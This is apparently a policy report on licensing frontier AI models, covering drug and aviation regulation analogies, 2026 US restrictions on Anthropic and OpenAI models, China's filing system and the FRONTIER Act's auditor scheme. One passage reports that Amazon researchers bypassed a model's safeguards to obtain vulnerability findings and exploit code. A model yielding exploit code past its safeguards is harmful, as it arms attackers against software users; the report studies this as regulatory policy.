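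Drug regulators have nonetheless become faster. Guha and colleagues cite median review times of 2.8 years for 1986 to 1992 and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS protested outside the FDA's headquarters, which made the harm from delay visible. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund more reviewers, who work to target dates. Researchers found that some of the speedup may have come from accepting weaker evidence, so pressure on officials can also make them too lenient.

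It is hard to say whether an AI official would be more afraid of approving a dangerous model or of holding back a safe one. Holding back a drug harms unknown patients, but holding back a model would harm a rich company with lobbyists. If a criminal used an approved model, investigators might be unable to tell which model it was, so nobody would blame the official who approved it. And under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, an official could let a doubtful model through without signing anything, by missing the deadline.

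### Would licences protect the leading companies?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, draws on that experience to argue against licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). During his tenure, the FCC oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasters first received their licences on terms meant to encourage competition, fairness and a variety of voices, but over the years the industry got many of those terms weakened or removed and kept the licences. Wheeler expects AI licences to enrich the companies already leading the field in much the same way.

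A broadcasting licence keeps rivals out because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, but any number of AI developers could hold a licence if they met the conditions. This weakens the comparison, and Wheeler himself observes that algorithms are not scarce in the way airwaves are.

The cost of meeting the conditions can still keep newcomers out. Guha and colleagues cite a study of 63 new medicines that put the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion. Carpenter and Ezell say the main cost of approval is the experiments before the agency's decision. The added cost might be modest for a leading AI developer. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the most capable models cost more than $100 million to train, and projected $1 billion by 2027, so a review costing several million would hardly determine who could compete. The burden would fall mainly on a growing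 company whose next model would be its first above the threshold, because it would have to set up a compliance department that its larger rivals already had.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work better when an industry has few firms, because officials can watch all of them. If so, making the regulator's job easier would conflict with the public's interest in competition. An agency would also know the staff and methods of the companies it dealt with every month, and might review a new applicant more slowly, which would favour the leading companies even if every official were honest.

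A licensing agency might also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the firms it regulates. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors to a higher chance that a state requires licences in health care. They suspect that some AI companies support regulation because it would shut out competitors. OpenAI and Microsoft both called for licensing in 2023. Their support is a reason to read the conditions of a licence closely, but a company can also want rules because it fears what a careless rival might do.

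Wheeler would instead have a new agency set standards for everyone who offers AI, not just for a few large developers. His favourite example is the toy Tickle Me Elmo. It emitted a weak radio signal, so it had to meet the FCC's limits on interference, but the agency did not tell the manufacturer how to build it. This approach works well for effects that engineers can measure easily, but there is no comparable measurement for the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic. To prevent irreversible harm, a standard for everyone would also have to be enforced before release, which would make it very close to a licence.

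The argument that licensing would damage competition is weaker if fewer companies need a licence. A regulator can meet much of this objection by setting a high threshold for requiring a licence, publishing the reasons for each decision and helping newcomers with their first application. But a high threshold also exempts more models from licensing.

### Models that would escape

As technology improves, a fixed compute threshold could overload the regulator and still miss a dangerous model. *Certified Safe* estimated that the computation used to train models had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. At that rate, the computation used to train today's leading model would be about a sixteenth of that used to train the leading model in two years' time. The law would therefore cover more and more models that were no longer near the frontier, while small but capable models such as o1-mini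 would still fall below the threshold.

Congress could let the regulator change the threshold, or combine it with a measure of capability. Either would help, although companies would then lobby the regulator over the threshold. A threshold based on customer numbers would be worse. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licences for dominant technology platforms, which their bill identified partly by their number of users. Guha and colleagues note that such a test would have missed OpenAI before it released ChatGPT.

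Open weights are harder to regulate. Wheeler compares them to pirate radio. His agency once closed a station run from a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, which inspectors could find by following its signal. A downloaded model running in someone's home gives off no such signal. Licensing can stop an American company from publishing weights, but it cannot recall copies already available or stop a developer abroad from publishing its own.

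The initial training of a frontier model is easier to detect than later changes to it, because it needs a large data centre and a lot of electricity and money. Cloud companies could report such projects. A foreign developer wanting to sell its model to American businesses would also have a reason to apply for a licence, as foreign drug makers do with the FDA. The regulator would therefore have some influence over models that companies offer as a service, but very little over weights that anyone can download.

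Other countries might follow a strict regulator rather than undercut it. European rules for medicines were once weaker than American ones, and Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe moved towards the American standard. But a bad drug sold only in another country poses little risk to Americans, while a dangerous model published there could reach them the same day. Licensing AI therefore depends much more on agreement between governments than licensing drugs does.

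### What American law allows

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a federal agency could not create such a system unless Congress passed a new law, partly because the Supreme Court expects agencies to have clear authority for major decisions. They also fear that ordinary federal rulemaking would be too slow for AI.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, relying on existing law, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the department was probably using export controls, which let it impose a licence requirement by letter without public comment. He found this authority plausible but an awkward fit. Export controls can apply to a model's weights,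 but the weights stay on Anthropic's computers when a foreigner uses the model, and it is far from clear that such use counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access.

The letter applied no published standard, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The two sides disagreed about whether the danger was serious. This order shows that politicians might use a regulator against a company they dislike, though critics of licensing usually worry that companies will control the regulator. Rozenshtein proposes that Congress set standards and a procedure, which would make licensing by law less arbitrary than the power officials have now.

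A company that was denied a licence might also claim that the government had violated its right to free speech. In the closest precedent, which began in the 1990s, export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing the encryption program Snuffle. A federal court agreed with him that software could be speech. As Mark and Scher describe the case, the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version of a program that instructs a machine rather than a human reader. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

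Model weights look more like object code than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly tell a machine what to do, unlike source code, which programmers use to express ideas to each other. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues instead that laws aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason for a law and has restricted speech no more than necessary. Paradis points to a 2024 case in which a majority of the Supreme Court said that social media companies, like newspapers, exercise editorial judgement when they choose what to show. A developer could argue that it makes similar choices when it trains a model to answer some questions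 and refuse others.

Mark and Scher think release approval would probably survive a constitutional challenge even if models count as speech. Courts almost always find direct bans on publishing unconstitutional, but they allow some licensing systems if the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a board that licensed films, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and quick access to a judge, and it put the burden of proof on the censor.

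That would be a problem for plans that put the burden of proof on the developer or, like *Certified Safe*, keep a model off the market until officials approve it. Courts review licensing rules less strictly when the rules apply regardless of what anybody says. The result might therefore depend on whether a judge thought that testing a model for its ability to help with pathogens examined its speech or its function.

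Courts have not settled this question even for milder laws. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish general information about their training data, and Elon Musk's xAI has challenged it. The case was before a federal appeals court in June 2026, and the outcome could depend on how strictly the judges examine the law, according to a Lawfare analysis from that month. A licensing law would restrict companies much more, so Congress should expect a lawsuit and draft the law's deadlines and appeal provisions with one in mind.

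### Boeing's 737 MAX and the limits of delegation

The aircraft comparison is attractive because American commercial aviation has had few deaths. *Certified Safe* counted only two between 2010 and its publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. A collision over Washington in January 2025 has since killed 67 people. The count also excludes deaths abroad in FAA-certified aircraft, including 346 in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019.

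The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf, while the manufacturer still pays them. On the 737 MAX, this arrangement covered work on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Before both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor made the software do this repeatedly.

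In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators convened by the FAA reported that the agency knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in checking it, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who were doing the FAA's work.

In September 2020, the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of such employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

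The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that FAA engineers did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. FAA guidance also dealt poorly with new technology in existing designs such as the MAX, a revision of a 1960s airliner. An AI regulator would face this problem constantly, because developers keep adding new abilities to old models.

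One of the inquiries, by a committee the Transportation Secretary appointed, defended the delegation system in January 2020 and recommended improving it. Congress kept the system but passed a law in December 2020 under which the FAA approves the individual employees who do the delegated work and can punish a manufacturer for interfering with them.

An AI agency would probably have fewer experts than the FAA and no comparable set of rules, so it would have to delegate more. The MAX inquiries suggest that repeating a sample of the company's experiments, as *Certified Safe* proposes, is not enough if the company can leave the most worrying part out of the file. The agency would need staff who understood each model well enough to decide for themselves what to check, and the company's engineers would need a safe way to report problems. Outside examiners could report problems without fearing a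 boss at the company, though they might still fear losing the company as a client.

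## What happened where governments already decide which models are released?

American law lets companies decide whether to release their AI models, but in June 2026 the federal government caused Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. China has required clearance for public chatbots since August 2023. Both cases show how approval works in practice, although neither government was trying to build the kind of system that *Certified Safe* describes.

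### The order of 2 June

The American events began in April, when Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Its section on frontier models covers only hacking, not biological weapons. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

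In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether an unfinished model would qualify and could give the government early access to it. The developer and officials would then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that defend critical infrastructure, to receive the model before everyone else.

The clause that rules out a mandatory licence covers only the order's section on frontier models, and another clause preserves all the powers agencies already have under other laws. The order therefore did not stop agencies from using those powers to require a licence, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

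### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: an export licence

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter four days later. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites Bloomberg's report that the letter threatened criminal charges.

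As Rozenshtein had suspected, the department was using export controls. It issued an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

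Neither ground fits well. The military-intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Three advisory opinions the department issued between 2009 and 2014 also support Rozenshtein's doubt about whether using a model counts as an export. Under those opinions, using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

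The public learned the reasons for the order indirectly. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and reported that several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic did not respond seriously. Both accounts could be true, since a company can be slow to answer a complaint about a minor flaw.

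In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the department whether it had tested other models against the same standard and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the order, who would decide, and when. A company applying for an ordinary licence could expect to know these things at the start.

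### How Commerce lifted the controls

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued a second letter removing the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex and for foreign staff of those organisations and of Anthropic. According to Axios, which saw the letter, Lutnick had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 remained, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who would use the model, because they could check a short list of organisations but not the general public.

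A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary programming. Anthropic also says CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think so highly of the old safeguards, it is hard to see what justified a worldwide restriction.

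The department's reasons for ending the controls are also known mostly through the press. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Fortune reported that Lutnick said on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Another developer could not tell from either explanation whether its own model would pass.

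### GPT-5.6: a request

The US government published no legal instrument for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked the company to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios, the US government had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

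OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which is milder than Roytburg and Nolan's (2026) report in Fortune that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent, because it would keep the best tools from many people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

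According to the unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CAISI tested the model and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the source said the administration had given the company a "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI itself spoke of a green light, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the talks.

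A White House official rejected this description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, and decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official also said the June order bars compulsory preclearance, a claim that goes further than the order's text. But no known order prevented OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 in June, and the company had agreed to wait.

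### Was this licensing?

In August, Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now set the standards for new models and decided who got early access and when the public got access. He saw the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. He warned that because the rules were secret, a president could give a new model to one party's campaign before an election and refuse it to the other's, though he had no evidence that this had happened.

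Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies rather than models, reached a similar conclusion in late June in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Ball had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. His post opens with a disclaimer that nothing in it is an official or unofficial view of OpenAI, one of the companies affected. His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. He thought every week of delay mattered because developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up.

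Ball also predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. But officials approved Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without one, and both models reached the public in early July, before the administration had finished its framework. The approvals solved the companies' immediate problem but left the next developer with no better idea of what to expect.

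The charge of licensing is correct for Fable and Mythos, since the letter required a licence. For GPT-5.6, it depends on whether OpenAI felt free to refuse. Conner reasonably assumes that the company had noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. But Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment may not fully explain its cooperation.

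The administration based its case on the danger rather than the procedure. An unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. The critics mostly accept that concern. Ball called the government's security worries serious and legitimate, and Conner wrote that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate too. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic lost more from the June letter than any other company, but two days before receiving the letter it had called for a power to block releases.

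### Who did the testing?

CAISI was poorly equipped for this work. Ball wrote that the administration had hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run it, then fired him within days. Ball added that the remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos, and could not communicate with other agencies. The order cannot have stopped all of CAISI's work until July, because CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards in June and tested GPT-5.6 before that model's release. Both tests relied on the companies' help. Anthropic later promised to provide the government with staff and computing power for future testing.

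Under the June order, the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered. The order does not name CAISI, and it involves CAISI's parent institute, NIST, only for consultation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new assessments might build on CAISI's existing work, which also covers biological and chemical weapons.

During the summer, the unit with the most relevant experience ran tests, but others decided what to do with the results. Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic, and Altman negotiated with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Two companies can get the attention of two cabinet secretaries for a fortnight, but a smaller developer might wait much longer.

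### A framework that nobody could read

*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026, in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES) reported that the administration was close to finishing the voluntary framework by late July. It was still unclear how reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether companies could really refuse. The administration finalised the framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

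It remained so on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Keeping test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to pass them. But a government could still publish the topics tested and the pass mark, as an examination board can.

In the autumn the administration also turned to the companies' own controls. On 3 December it met six firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI, that had signed a voluntary accord with it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the firms agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to aim for a board committee's review by 31 January 2027. These dates are much clearer than anything publicly known about the release framework,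 but they apply to the companies, not to officials reviewing a model.

The American AI Security Act, a bill in Congress, would replace informal requests with compulsory review by the National Security Agency. MeriTalk reports that the review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking, and that the Commerce Department would have to write regulations for it. The bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's prospects now depend partly on the Congress that meets in January, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

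### China's filing system

China's rules are public and apply to far more companies. Since 15 August 2023, interim measures have required a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before it offers the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general chatbots. Companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China are exempt, so the system does not cover models that a developer uses only in-house.

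The company first tests itself. A technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, but also the promotion of terrorism and violence;
- discrimination;
- commercial wrongdoing, such as breaches of intellectual property;
- violations of people's rights, including privacy;
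- answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses, such as medical advice.

The standard also sets pass marks. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Staff must check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them and find at least 90 percent acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set of questions it should answer. The 5 percent limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything difficult. The company sends its assessment to the regulator's local office, where officials test the service themselves before it goes to the national regulator.

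China's regulator had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and more than 600 by November 2025. Products built on an already cleared model can usually go through a simpler local registration. China has therefore shown that a government can review hundreds of services without halting its AI industry.

Clearance can take months, though. The rules on algorithms give officials 30 working days to complete a filing once the papers are in order, but the security assessment as a whole has no published time limit. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou who said officials had come to the company's office to examine its model. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked its peers what to change, and passed on the second attempt after a months-long process. This is one company's experience, and later applicants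 may have had an easier time.

The system mainly regulates content. Under the 2024 standard, companies should also watch for long-term dangers, including AI that deceives people or copies itself, and for models that help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. But the pass marks cover the 31 listed risks, and none requires a company to measure how much a model would help a skilled attacker, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking.

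### Criteria, deadlines and appeals

The table compares the two American restrictions with China's system.

| Procedure | Could a company know the standard in advance? | Deadline for officials | How could it challenge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce letters to Anthropic | No | None published | By suing, as a customer did |
| White House request to OpenAI | No | None published | There was no formal decision to challenge |
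| Chinese filing | Largely; the tests and pass marks are public | 30 working days for the algorithm filing; none for the whole process | Under general administrative law; the measures contain no special appeal |

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. This testing did not protect the company, because nobody had defined a passing result, and three days after the release a single report could reopen the question of whether the safeguards were adequate. Commerce could have published a general rule, and Mayer Brown suggests that it could still use an existing export-control category to set technical thresholds for every developer. Published criteria alone would not have been enough, because a company that fails also needs to know why,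 as the company in Hangzhou discovered.

Deadlines are harder to judge. The American restrictions lasted 18 and 13 days, less than the 30 days of early access that the June order allows and much less than the months in Hangzhou. They were short because senior officials gave two companies their personal attention. No rule limited how long either restriction could last.

The request to OpenAI was the gentlest of the three procedures and probably the hardest to challenge in court. A company that agrees to a request has no formal refusal to show a judge, and it may not want to annoy the officials who will see its next model. A law that gave companies a right of appeal would therefore also need to require officials to put such requests in writing.

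Neither country's experience shows whether approval prevents catastrophes. No known disaster followed the release of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 in July, but perhaps none would have followed a June release either. The clearest safety improvement was Anthropic's new classifier, but by the company's account it blocked something that weaker models on the market could already do. The restriction also took Mythos 5 away from cyber defenders for two weeks. OpenAI made many changes to get GPT-5.6 released, but outsiders cannot judge whether they made the model safer without knowing what they were.

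## How would a licence for auditors work?

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a system in which a government decides what result it wants, licenses several private regulators to achieve it, and requires each company to hire one of them. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would regulate. They released the first version of the paper in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, and a law journal published the latest version in 2026.

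The government can state the result it wants as a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent payments, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Suppose it wants banks to let through no more than one fraudulent payment in 10,000. A private regulator applies for a licence by showing that its methods achieve this. One regulator might send inspectors, while another might build software that samples every bank's payments. Each bank chooses a regulator, pays it and follows its rules. The government checks the fraud figures and can withdraw a regulator's licence if its banks keep missing the target.

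### Why use private regulators?

Hadfield and Clark start from two complaints about existing AI rules. Legislators and officials are slow to turn general aims into technical requirements, so they often leave that work to standards bodies in which industry has a large say. These bodies must then make value judgements, such as how much danger to accept for faster innovation, but they do not answer to voters. In a regulatory market, elected governments would choose the goals and private specialists would work out the methods.

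The main arguments for licensing private auditors are expertise, speed and competition. A private body can pay AI experts what they would earn elsewhere, which federal agencies find hard to do. It can also replace an outdated test within days, while an agency may need months of public consultation to change a rule. If several bodies compete for clients, each has a reason to invent better and cheaper tools for checking AI systems. Hadfield and Clark think that these tools are essential and that governments are unlikely to build them.

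A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, and governments could agree to accept each other's tests. A developer would then not need a separate examination in every market. This might make a country more willing to join a common system, though it would not stop a foreign company from publishing dangerous weights.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the model of independent verification organisations (IVOs), makes a similar case. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. He would rather have competing verifiers that are accountable for real-world outcomes than perfect but fixed rules. Some people in industry like the idea too. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to companies, called in 2024 for a market in AI testing firms.

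A private regulator has more power than an auditor, who only checks and reports. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would write the detailed rules, check whether companies follow them and penalise those that do not. The IVOs now proposed in Congress would have powers between the two. They would choose their own tests and recommend changes, but they could not fine a developer or order it to do anything.

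### Competition and rare disasters

Competition could also make private regulators worse, because companies may prefer a lenient one. The early version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), therefore does not let private regulators compete on how well they achieve public goals. The government would hold them all to the same result, so they would presumably compete on price, convenience and the quality of their tools.

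Licensing works only if the government can tell whether a licensed regulator is achieving the required result. Bank fraud, for example, is easy to count. If 1 percent of the payments approved by one regulator's banks are fraudulent, and 5 percent of those approved by another's, samples of 1,000 approved payments from each group will contain about 10 and 50 frauds, and officials could identify the worse regulator within a day.

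AI-caused catastrophes would be too rare for officials to judge verifiers by their records. Suppose a careful verifier keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent a year and a careless one lets it rise to 5 percent. After ten years, the careful verifier would have about a 90 percent chance of a clean record, but the careless one would still have about a 60 percent chance. Officials could tell them apart by their records only after catastrophes had happened.

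A government that wants to prevent catastrophes would therefore have to judge verifiers by their methods and by smaller failures, such as a safeguard that testers break. Judging methods takes much of the expertise that officials were supposed not to need. Officials would make fewer judgements, because a handful of verifiers might examine dozens of models, but each judgement would be just as hard. Hadfield and Clark do not claim that regulatory markets suit every problem, and catastrophic risk is a harder case than fraud or traffic accidents.

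### From the June draft to the July bill

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), companies that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months to check whether the companies followed their own safety frameworks. The draft would have put CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, in charge and given it $300 million over three years.

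The draft would also have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models. This federal override of state law, called preemption, would have lasted three years, and the audit requirements would have expired after the same period unless Congress renewed them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and the consumer group Public Citizen among the critics of preemption. Two technology trade groups supported the draft. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

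Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which keeps the part on frontier models but changes it substantially. In the House text, IVOs licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and the auditors who check compliance would no longer need a licence. The audit requirements would have no expiry date, and preemption would be permanent but cover fewer subjects.

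Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption and its auditing provisions.

### Three sizes of developer

The bill sorts developers by how much they earn and spend. Every company in the table has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The amounts are totals for the previous three years and include affiliated companies. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

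| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model when deploying it, or earlier; report serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; have a compliance audit every year; report risks from internal use |
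| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an IVO to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

A company moves up a tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned $3 billion would not need an IVO, even if it had the most capable model in the world. A laboratory that kept its models to itself and sold almost nothing would not need a safety framework either, unless it belonged to a larger group whose revenue counted. These thresholds protect small businesses, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its models can do.

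The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds, including the one for training compute, but not lower them. Raising them would help if training became so cheap that thousands of harmless models passed 10^26 operations. But developers might instead learn to build dangerous models with less computation, as OpenAI's small but capable o1-mini suggests. Congress would then have to pass another law to lower the compute threshold.

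Large and very large developers must register by filing a statement with their name, addresses and contacts. They must renew the statement every year and pay a fee. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did so in the previous five years.

This is a light form of licence, because a company needs a current statement to operate but officials cannot refuse a complete one. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply. Congress could later turn registration into a real developer licence by adding conditions to the statement, because the law would already forbid unregistered companies to operate.

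For its yearly compliance audit, a large developer hires any competent outside auditor, provided neither has a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports whether the company substantially followed its framework, describes any important departures and assesses its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report with sensitive passages removed. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The penalty gives every developer a reason to write a framework that is easy to follow, so the largest developers also need somebody to judge the framework itself.

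### What an IVO has to show

To get a licence, an organisation would send the Under Secretary a plan. The plan has to explain:

- which tests, measurements and methods it would use to judge a developer's safeguards;
- how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer had made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date as the technology changes;
- which subcontractors it would use, and what qualifications they and its own staff have.

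The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable safeguards in the models it assesses. Panels of experts on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, could advise on the decision.

No test can prove a model safe, so an Under Secretary who took the word "ensure" literally would license nobody. To get the system started, the Under Secretary would have to accept a plan that looked reasonable. Fathom considers it a strength that the bill does not fix any testing method in law. The drawback is that the first Under Secretary would have a great deal of influence over how strict verification is, by setting minimum requirements for assessments and choosing whom to license.

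The IVO also has to weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will probably bring $50 billion of benefits, and the worst disaster it could contribute to would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of that disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of such an unlikely event.

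An IVO would also have to decide what counts as a benefit, and whether a developer's profits count as much as a patient's recovery. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make such decisions. The bill sets the general standard but leaves most of the weighing to the IVO, so part of the problem Hadfield and Clark set out to solve would remain unless the Under Secretary's regulations were more specific.

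If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. Very large developers would have to retain an IVO within a year of the day the Under Secretary first licensed one that had room for a client. If that happened on 1 January 2028, existing developers would have until 1 January 2029. If no suitable organisation ever got a licence, the duty would never begin.

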